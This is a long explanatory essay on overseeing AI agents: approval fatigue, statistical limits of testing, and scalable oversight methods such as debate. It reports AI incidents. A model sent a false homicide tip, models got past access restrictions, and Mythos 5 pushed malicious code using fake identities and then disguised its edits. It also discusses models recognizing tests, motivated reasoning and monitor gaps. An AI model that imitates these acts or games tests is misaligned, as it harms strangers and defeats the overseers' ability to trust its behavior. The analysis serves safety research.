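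The August experiment is strong evidence that people stop reading prompts, at least in a test environment. The claim that months of overseeing agents weaken a person's skill has less support. It rests more on self-reports and on research into other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Their main reply is that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorize an action before it happens, which requires following a whole plan as it unfolds. This is a fair distinction, but people could also adapt by replacing step-by-step approval with something better. Judging by the usage data, experienced users already seem to be trying to do that.

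The paper proposes many remedies. Some reduce the number of decisions a person has to make. Developers can set out in advance what the agent may do without asking, let software check anything that doesn't need judgment, and present related actions together. Other remedies slow the person down at important moments. A reviewer might have to write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or choose between several options instead of only clicking "approve". Employers can schedule breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and make sure they don't gain from approving the agent's actions.

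Mitchell and colleagues did not test these remedies on agents, but the August experiment gives some idea of which would help most. Breaks might prevent the fall from 17% to 5%, but they wouldn't do much about the 83% of dangerous commands that people approved early on. Cutting the number of routine prompts looks more promising, because each remaining prompt would stand out more.

Another proposal is to plant errors in the agent's output and see whether the reviewer catches them. The August experiment did essentially this, with one planted error per person. An employer who planted errors regularly could identify poor reviewing quickly. A reviewer who catches 90% of planted errors will miss three in a row about once in a thousand times, while one who catches 13.6% will miss three in a row about 64% of the time. Planted errors also give reviewers something to find, which Mackworth's observers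 seldom had. However, the practice amounts to workplace surveillance, as the paper acknowledges, and people may learn to recognize planted errors without getting better at spotting real ones.

### What late detection costs

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. It was taking part in an automated test in which it invented and carried out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a form for reporting information about the case. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

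The test's instructions were fairly careful. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that they barred the model from signing in to sites, opening accounts, giving out personal details, buying things or sending anything destructive. They didn't rule out submitting forms. Whoever wrote them had apparently not considered that an invented answer on a form could mislead a murder investigation, and it is hard to anticipate every such case.

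Anthropic found the false homicide tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the company told the police on October 7. The police had not known about the tip until then, and they called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that when the police searched their records, they found that the tip had gone to spam and never reached an investigator. The spam filter prevented the harm without any action by the people responsible for the agent.

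This was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9. In others, Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, or got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. That was partly luck, since a more damaging action could have caused irreversible harm over 72 days.

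Searching the records afterwards is a huge job. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests because a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly closed environment to the internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. It missed the fourth, which dated from January 2026 and was not discovered until August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any. Reviewing those for one minute each would take a person about 77 years of full-time work.

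Software can act sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This would work better on the four break-ins than on the police tip, because the model in Philadelphia was supposed to be on the internet and was filling in a public form. Anthropic has also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring catches such behavior. Its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that a Claude model also took unsanctioned actions in an outside test, in 9 of 43 runs of a UK AI Security Institute evaluation.

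A human reviewer might not have stopped the false tip. Almost anyone would refuse if asked directly whether to send the police an invented statement about a killing. But they might well approve the same request if it were the two-hundredth form they had seen that evening, with the text already filled in and an "approve" button beneath it.

### Where a person's attention is worth most

People seem to supervise best when the decision depends on something that only they know. A plan is short, it arrives before anything has happened, and the user can compare it with what they wanted. This probably explains much of why users reject 39% of plans but 3% of individual actions. But the flowchart experiment showed that an agent may not carry out an approved plan properly, so approving plans can't replace checking the individual steps.

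In the February data, the most common reason people gave for interrupting the agent was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were mostly steering the work, which people can do without inspecting every command.

Agents can make supervision easier by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of the cases where it stopped itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments, and an agent that doesn't realize it has misunderstood will not ask. But a person can answer a question such as "should refunds count toward the total?" in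 a few seconds, and the answer may prevent a mistake they would have missed in the finished code.

Rare actions with serious consequences are the other obvious candidate. Only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible in the February study. For the agent that takes 500 actions an hour, that would be four. A person could spend five minutes on each and have 40 minutes left for other work. The 0.8% estimate comes from an AI model's classification and covers a wide mix of tasks, so an agent that manages a company's servers might take many more irreversible actions. These actions also have to be picked out from the rest, and if software does this, the person never sees the dangerous ones it misses.

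Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The testers in its experiment also faced a rare decision with serious consequences, and most got it wrong, but the prompt looked like all the others and arrived among them. The same experiment could test whether people would do much better with four prompts an hour, by varying how many harmless requests come before the dangerous one and how different it looks.

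## What does watched behavior show about behavior nobody watched?

Nobody can read everything an agent does, so overseers check some runs and trust the rest. Suppose an agent fails at random in a share $p$ of its runs. The chance that $n$ runs contain no failure is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

At a failure rate of 1%, 300 runs in a row come out clean about 5% of the time, and at any higher rate they do so less often. An overseer who has seen 300 clean runs can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 1%. In general the upper bound is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.)

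| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time to review them at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2.5 working years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 250 working years |

Agents take so many actions that even a standard as strict as one disaster per million actions can still allow frequent disasters. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions an hour causes a disaster about every 2,000 hours. A company that ran 1,000 of these agents around the clock would have about 12 disasters a day.

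The bound also covers only failures that an overseer would notice. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers fixed 39% of silent defects. If reviewers catch the same share of an agent's failures, 300 reviews that find nothing are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 2.6%. No number of reviews can bound the rate of failures that leave the same trace as a success.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

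Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Crashes in the United States kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time.

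This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that nobody dies. To measure a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury could show that the injury rate is acceptable. Safety becomes harder to measure as cars get safer, because there are fewer accidents to count.

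Companies have now driven far more miles, but still not enough. CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) reports that Waymo, a robotaxi company, has driven 96 million miles with passengers. Even if nobody had died over that distance, the rule of three would allow a death rate almost three times that of human drivers.

Safety engineers still argue about the RAND calculation. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, Koopman (2025) called it dated, partly because each software update or change in driving conditions may invalidate earlier experience. Ladkin (2025) replied that nothing about it was dated, since it concluded that nobody could demonstrate safety this way. The two points are compatible, because if updates invalidate part of the record, a developer needs even more miles.

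The rule of three holds only if the runs are independent, later conditions match the tested ones, and the agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. The last assumption hardly needs stating for a car, but it does for an AI agent. A security test in July 2026 gave reasons to doubt all three.

### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had seven models search a simulated network for protected data. To see the most the models could do, it left internet access on and had the developers' misuse filters switched off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2.

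In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer, who approves changes, to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran. The behavior began on July 25. On July 28, the security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving a test system, and staff then read the agent's record and found the malicious code. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But a stranger who had never agreed to oversee the agent was the one who kept the code out of the project.

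AISI says its own choices partly enabled the behavior. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

A small sample could easily have missed all this. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), so someone who watched five of those runs at random would have had a 29% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The five models with clean records averaged about nine runs each, and nine clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%. Their records therefore don't show that they were any safer than Mythos 5.

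The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these, so the first agent's misconduct made theirs easier.

The assumption that conditions hadn't changed was also wrong. Models had become more capable, and weaker models' good record is poor evidence of how a stronger one will behave. AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough.

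### Telling the model that the target was real

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. If it sincerely believed this, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI by replaying the run (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

A long run produces more text than a model can take in at once, so software periodically replaces that text with a summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and let the model continue from there. A simulator supplied realistic responses to the model's commands, so nothing reached the real internet. The edits included up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer had no connection to the exercise and that the attack would affect real people.

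With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate under these conditions is probably at least 88%.

The clarifications did change what the model said. With about four of them, when the researchers interrupted it to ask, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It could evidently draw the right conclusion from the summary, but it attacked anyway when it went back to the task. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack worked much better, although it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

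Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. How much the models' answers differed from their behavior depended on the question, and when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in three models. These results are still a good reason for an overseer who can't watch every run not to trust an agent's answer about how it would judge a situation.

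Mythos 5 also gave bad arguments for its claim that the maintainer was simulated. It often inferred that an AI was running the project because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though plenty of human programmers keep such a file. Every clearly invalid argument that the researchers found favored the conclusion that let the model carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training favors models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they had no access to the training details.

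### Rates across eight models

The researchers wrote 100 simulated security exercises to find out whether the incident was a fluke. They ran each exercise several times on each of eight models and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why the models stopped when they did.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping |
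|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

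For Opus 5.5, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1%. But its 300 runs were three attempts at each of 100 exercises. If the three attempts at an exercise always had the same result, the 300 runs would be equivalent to only 100 independent runs, and the bound would be 3%.

GPT-5.5 has the longer clean record, with a bound of 0.6%, but that record is arguably less reassuring. The model mostly held back because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so it might attack where the obstacles are smaller. The bound would not apply there because the conditions would be different.

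Based on its own tests before release, Anthropic described Mythos 5's behavior as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. But in AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. Part of that gap may be an artifact, since most of the Opus 4.8 runs ended early when the model reached the limit on how much text it could handle.

### When the agent recognizes the test

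The falling rates among newer Anthropic models would be clearly good news if the models didn't know they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, a test of whether it would behave as intended, in only 2% of runs. But when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it gave that kind of answer 45% of the time. The newer Anthropic models did much better on both measures.

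In the replays, the researchers also noticed that models which suspected an alignment test generally didn't attack. They think this may explain part of Opus 5.5's good record. The evidence is a correlation, and models that ask whether they are in a test may simply be more careful. AISI can't separate the two explanations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being tested.

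The problem of models recognizing tests has been growing since at least 2025. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that year, far better than earlier models at telling when it was in a test. For Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that in about 29% of transcripts, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. Such counts probably understate test awareness, because Anthropic also reports that models don't always put that awareness into words.

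Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and that it suspects one in 29% of 300 clean runs. Only the other 213 runs are evidence of how it behaves unwatched, so the bound rises from 1% to 1.4%. That loss is modest if suspicion falls on runs at random, but the institute reports that Mythos Preview's suspicion rose sharply in the scenarios that matter most for losing control of an AI, such as resisting shutdown. If a model recognized 95% of those scenarios as tests, only 15 of 300 clean runs would count, and the bound would be about 20% (the exact formula gives 18%).

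Awareness can also raise the measured rate. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had thought the targets were real, in which case 32% overstates the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of a problem. The attacks were out of scope even inside the simulation, and models can be wrong about whether they are in one. OpenAI found that its models suspected a simulation in 0.76% of real internal work, and Mythos 5 attacked a real person it had described as simulated.

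### Searching for failures on purpose

Testers can set up the situations in which an agent seems most likely to fail, rather than sampling at random. AISI did this with its 100 exercises, and Anthropic did it in the summer of 2026 with models from six developers. One confirmed failure proves that the agent can fail, which may be all a developer needs to know before working on a fix.

Targeted tests can tighten the bound if someone knows how often the dangerous situation comes up. Suppose an agent gets stuck on a task with a tempting way to cheat once in 10,000 runs. If it behaves well in 300 tests of that situation, it fails in at most about 1% of such cases, so these cases add at most one failure per million runs. Random sampling would take 3 million runs to establish the same limit. Kalra and Paddock's work prompted similar suggestions for cars, and Automotive Fleet's *New testing methods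 urged for self driving cars* lists accelerated testing and simulators among them.

This works only if the tests resemble the real situation and the list of dangerous situations is complete. AISI hadn't anticipated that agents would use their internet access to target real people, so that wouldn't have been on the list. Results also vary widely with the scenario. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of its simulated runs of Mythos 5.1, the model that AISI caught in 0.3% of runs. Neither figure measures how often the model acts this way in ordinary use.

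Test results also depend on where the test begins. UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 sabotaged safety research spontaneously. But when sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview continued it about twice as often as Opus 4.6. Testers would have missed this difference if they had checked only whether models start sabotage themselves.

### More realistic tests and random audits

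If agents recognize tests, testers can try to make the tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. However, two of the models often refused the work, and a run that ends in a refusal shows little about what the model would have done otherwise. A realistic test lets more of the clean runs count toward the bound, but it can't show that the model believed the situation was real, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

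Realistic exercises can also let agents reach strangers. AISI had left access to the real internet on in July because it was the most realistic option. It is now building finer controls that are meant to prevent contact with strangers while keeping the exercises lifelike.

Random audits of real work avoid the problem of imitation. If a company picks finished runs at random and reads them, the agent can't know which ones it will pick, and the runs come from the conditions the company cares about. The rule of three therefore applies more directly here than anywhere else, so 3,000 clean audits support a bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. But an audit comes too late to prevent the failures it finds, and it is only as reliable as its reviewer. If the reviewer is an AI monitor, the agent's own reasoning may mislead it. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in one of Anthropic's earlier incidents,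 the company's monitor would probably have missed the behavior because the model had reasoned its way to a justification.

A search through old records covers more behavior than an audit, but it puts an upper limit on the number of bad cases only if someone knows how much it misses. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI scanned about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behavior. If people then read 300 of the transcripts that such a scan had cleared and found nothing, about 400 bad ones could still remain. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts found all four break-ins that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. That is encouraging, but a scan that catches only half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time.

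### Combining behavior with other evidence

An engineer who understands how a system works may have good reason to expect a failure rate far lower than testing could establish. Three hundred runs without a failure would then add almost nothing to the engineer's confidence, which would rest on that understanding. Ladkin notes that calculations starting from a prior estimate run into limits similar to RAND's. For AI agents, the reasons to expect a low failure rate would have to come from something other than behavior, such as evidence from inside the model about whether it recognized the test.

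The Institute for Security and Technology argues for relying less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorization. The rule of three gives a rough guide to how large each stage should be. After $n$ runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate implies about three failures in the next $n$ runs, provided that conditions stay the same. A company could therefore limit each stage to about as many runs as it has already completed without a failure, and pause when something goes wrong.

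Whether three failures are tolerable depends on how much harm each could cause. A coding agent that can't reach a live database can't delete it, however badly it behaves. Restrictions like this don't change the bound on the agent's failure rate, but they let an overseer accept a higher one. AISI concluded in July that good containment shouldn't depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries.

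## How could AI assistance let people judge work they cannot judge alone?

Suppose an agent has moved ten million customer records from an old database to a new one and reports success. The record counts match and the tests pass. But the old database left a field blank for customers who had refused marketing emails, and the new one treats a blank as consent. One line in a 200,000-line log shows this setting. A manager would understand the problem immediately on seeing that line, but probably wouldn't find it alone.

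Most proposals for scalable oversight use AI to point the manager to that line. They differ in what the manager must be able to check and in how much they depend on the AI being trustworthy.

### Criticism from a second model

The simplest proposal is to train another model to critique the work. For example, the critic might write that blank fields now count as consent and point the manager to the line in the log where they can check this. This relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find.

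*Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained such a critic for code. People inserted a bug into a program that ChatGPT had written and recorded what the bug was. OpenAI then used RLHF to train the critic to point out flaws helpfully. Leike warned that the choice of planted flaws matters a lot and that natural ones are hard to make. A critic trained on coding mistakes may not catch problems with consent.

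The manager can check any flaw the critic reports, but can't confirm that the critic has reported every flaw. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) offers a partial solution, in which a person accepts a model's answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is one in four and the checks are independent, a false claim passes five of them about once in a thousand times. Persuasive writing then makes no difference, but someone has to devise checks with a known error rate, and nobody knows the error rate for noticing a misread blank.

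Leike also described a way to make the agent's account easier to check. One model tries to solve problems correctly, another tries to solve them incorrectly, and both try to convince a small verifier that they are right. The verifier learns to tell them apart, which pushes the first model toward explanations that a weaker reader can follow. This training needs problems with known answers, so the manager has to hope that the model will also explain migrations clearly.

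### Assistants that help evaluate other assistants

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling in 2018, which builds up to a hard evaluation through easier ones. The manager might begin with an assistant that compares two database manuals and lists every field whose meaning has changed. The manager can rate this work unaided, so RLHF can train the assistant. With its help, the manager rates a second assistant, which judges whether a set of tests covers everything the business needs. The manager then uses both assistants to rate the migration.

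In the 2024 talk, Leike justified this by arguing that if judging work is easier than doing it, an assistant that helps with judging has an easier job than the agent, and the assistant's own work should be easier still to judge. The manager has to be able to tell good help from bad at every level. A manager who never thinks about blank fields will train the first assistant to ignore them, and every later evaluation will have the same gap.

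### Breaking the question into parts

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into subquestions, an AI answers them, and the person combines the answers. The manager might ask whether every record arrived, whether every field still means the same thing, and whether the company could go back to the old database. The AI is then trained to give the combined answer directly. In the next round, it can answer subquestions as hard as the original question, so the manager can ask a harder one. To save people time, other models learn to imitate how they split questions and combine answers.

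The manager can avoid checking the whole migration, but has to know which subquestions matter and whether the answers support a conclusion. If nobody asks what a blank means, correct answers to every other subquestion will produce a false report of success. Errors in the AI's answers also affect every conclusion that depends on them. Irving and colleagues point out that useful subquestions may be too hard for people to think of, and that an opponent with a reason to look for weaknesses could help.

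### Debate

In debate, two AI models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each benefits from exposing the other's mistakes. Both can still give the same answer, such as that a migration succeeded, if neither expects to win by disagreeing.

Suppose a defender argues that the migration succeeded and a challenger argues that it changed who receives marketing emails. The defender replies that the agent copied the consent field exactly. The challenger points to the log line about blanks, and the manager reads that one line. The exchange can stay short because the challenger needs to refute only one point to win.

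Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. The manager must be able to judge the last point in dispute, even when it contradicts something the manager already believes. The debaters must also be about equally strong, or one could tell lies that the other can't expose. During training, an agent that acts in the world needs a separate debate for each action, so a reward model would have to judge most of these debates in the manager's place.

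### What a limited judge could decide in theory

The theory of debate comes from computational complexity, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. That field studies interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it has no reason to trust. Irving and colleagues modeled the human judge as a fast algorithm and asked which questions it could settle if both debaters played perfectly.

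| What the judge sees | Questions the judge can settle |
|---|---|
| The question | P: those the judge can answer quickly alone |
| A proposed answer | NP: those whose answers the judge can check quickly, however hard they are to find |
| An answer and one objection | Σ₂P: those with an answer that survives every objection |
| A long exchange | PSPACE: those a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes |

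Write $H(q,x,y)=1$ if the judge still accepts answer $x$ to question $q$ after hearing objection $y$. The defender can win a debate with one objection exactly when

$$\exists x\, \forall y:\ H(q,x,y)=1.$$

In words, some answer must exist that the judge accepts whatever the objection. Each further round adds another "there exists" or "for all".

A short exchange can settle a large question, as in a method that Irving and colleagues use for counting. Suppose the defender claims that all ten million records arrived intact. If this is false, at least one half of the records contains a damaged one, and the challenger says which half. They then divide that half, and so on, until after 24 divisions one record is left for the manager to compare in the two databases. The debaters have to be arguing about the right question, because this comparison would expose a damaged record but not the consent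 problem, where the manager would see the same blank in both databases.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how little the judge needs to read. The defender writes out every intermediate result of a calculation, the challenger points to one, and the judge checks it against the two results it came from. For a calculation with $m$ elementary steps, the judge reads at most about $\log_2 m + 3$ bits. For a billion steps, that is about 33 bits, 30 of which only identify the result to check.

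These theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never errs. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with PSPACE an analogy and don't expect practical AI systems to reach PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* also questions whether the result shows what a human could supervise and argues that research on scalable oversight should focus on learning.

### When nobody can find the flaw

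The challenger has to know where the damage is to name the damaged half of the records. Barnes pointed out in 2020 that a dishonest debater can exploit this by building an argument whose flaw would take too much work for anyone to find, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

The standard example uses the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that this number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A dishonest defender claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims separately that each range contains no factor. The challenger knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which.

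A similar problem could arise in the migration if the new database loses an order only when several transactions arrive in a particular sequence. If the day's totals don't add up, both debaters know that something is wrong, but neither may be able to find the sequence. The manager can't side with every challenger who says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest challenger could say that about any long argument.

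### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which the defender must write out a complete argument, with every step in a form that a person could check. The challenger points to one supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater can win with little more computation than the task requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays fixed as the task gets longer.

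Some steps are matters of opinion, such as whether a notice to customers is misleading. The defender then predicts what share of people would call it misleading, say 75%. If the challenger objects, a sample of raters answers the question, and the defender wins if the share who call the notice misleading is close enough to 75%.

A fixed number of judgments can still be very large. The published protocol requires $192d^2\log 100$ samples to settle an objection, where $d$ is 150 times a measure of how strongly the final answer depends on the judgments. If that measure is 1, that is about 20 million samples per objection. The proof establishes that the number doesn't grow with the length of the task, but a usable version of the protocol would need far smaller constants.

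The length of the written argument is a more basic limitation. A model may solve a problem quickly with rules of thumb learned from vast training data. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an argument for the solution that people could check might be too long for the model to write. For the migration, the defender would have to explain why every piece of the conversion code is correct in every case. Writing out only the disputed parts would avoid most of this work, but the defender could then rely on statements that nobody can check, which brings back the obfuscated arguments problem.

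### Making hidden flaws unprofitable

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) turns the challenger into an estimator. The defender, called the prover, still divides its claim into parts, and the estimator gives the probability that each part is true. To earn a reward, the prover must pick a part where the estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

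Suppose one of ten parts is false and neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives each part a 10% chance of being false. The defender will most likely pick a true part, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If it divides that part in the same way, the next estimates are off by about 1 point. The defender's reward depends on the size of the error, so it gains little from a flaw that neither debater can find.

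The number of parts has to stay small because, in the proof, the limit on the estimator's computation grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts. For ten parts, that factor is about a billion.

The argument must also be stable, meaning that if each part has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong, where $\rho$ is fairly small. Many claims about finished work fail this condition. The claim that all ten million records arrived intact is false if even one is damaged, so its $\rho$ is ten million. If all of them did arrive intact, the weaker claim that at least 99% did has a $\rho$ of only about 100. A stable case for the conversion code would rest on many overlapping tests, so that a mistake in one wouldn't change the conclusion.

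The protocol rejects correct arguments that aren't stable, so an agent that did the migration perfectly could still lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects it.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol in which debaters can dispute whether an argument meets the stability condition. The challenger can either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, which wins outright, or pick one part to examine further. Suppose the defender claims that most of 99 trial customers could use the new system, and lists 66 who could. If the claim is false, at most 49 could, so at least 17 names on the list are wrong, and a name picked at random has at least about a 26% chance of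 being one of them. If the defender had listed only 50 names, a single wrong one could make the claim false. The challenger would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so it can instead object that the argument is too sensitive.

When the argument has several levels, these chances multiply. With a one-in-four chance at each of three levels, a single debate exposes a lie one time in 64, and about 190 debates give a 95% chance of exposing it. By contrast, if each claim had 99 parts, checking everything could mean examining 970,299 items.

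Prover-estimator debate guarantees honesty only on average over many questions, and the estimator's winning strategy depends on what the defender does. In the newer protocol, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only ask for human judgments and can't use any knowledge of how people reach them.

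### What a correct verdict leaves open

Debaters can influence the manager even when the verdict is right. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a debater can often win with many true arguments and may choose among them for another purpose. A defender could prove that the migration succeeded using only examples that make the old database's supplier look incompetent.

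In Holland and colleagues' mathematical model, the defender shifts each probability estimate by too little for the challenger to win by objecting. The extra information these shifts convey can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues suggest having the challenger check whether the estimates lean consistently in one direction over several rounds, which limits the effect but gives the judge more to do.

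### Rewarding steps without rewarding their results

A strict version of process-based training rewards a step only for the overseer's approval and gives it no credit for its later consequences. Suppose the agent loosens a test early in the migration and passes that test two hours later. Training on the final result would reward both steps. Under the strict version, the agent learns to loosen tests only if the manager approves when it does so.

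The manager must be able to judge whether a step is sensible before seeing how it turns out. AI helpers can explain the likely consequences, but the manager has to trust them not to leave any out. Judging steps in advance removes the reward for a trick that succeeds later, but the manager may still approve a harmful step that looks harmless. It also limits what the agent can learn, because the agent gets no reward for a clever step whose value the manager can't foresee.

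Doubly efficient debate can also be a form of process-based training. The 2023 paper describes two models competing over whether the agent reached its result by reasoning that the judge would endorse.

### Learning well from imperfect labels

In weak-to-strong generalization, the manager labels past migrations as good or bad, making some mistakes, and trains a stronger model on those labels. The hope is that the model already has a concept of a successful migration and learns to apply it instead of copying the manager's mistakes. The method does not try to improve the manager's own judgment.

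Researchers study this by using a small model in place of the person. They train it on correct labels for half of the data and have it label the other half. Then they train a larger model on the small model's labels and compare it with a larger model trained on correct labels. Leike reported that training on the small model's labels recovered some of the larger model's ability on ordinary language tasks but little on reward modeling, which is closer to what oversight requires.

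The manager only has to be right often enough, and in a way that points to the intended idea. As with RLHF, mistakes that people share do the most damage. If managers always overlook the consent problem, their labels fit "looks successful to a manager" better than "is successful", and a strong model may learn to judge how work looks to a manager. Leike also cautioned that people differ from small models, so their mistakes may have different effects.

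### Restricting the agent when overseers are concerned

The methods so far are meant to produce better judgments. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) instead accepts imperfect judgments and limits what the agent may do. At each point, the agent proposes several actions and rates the value of each. One option is always a safe default, such as asking the manager. A group of overseers, which can be weaker AI models, scores every option.

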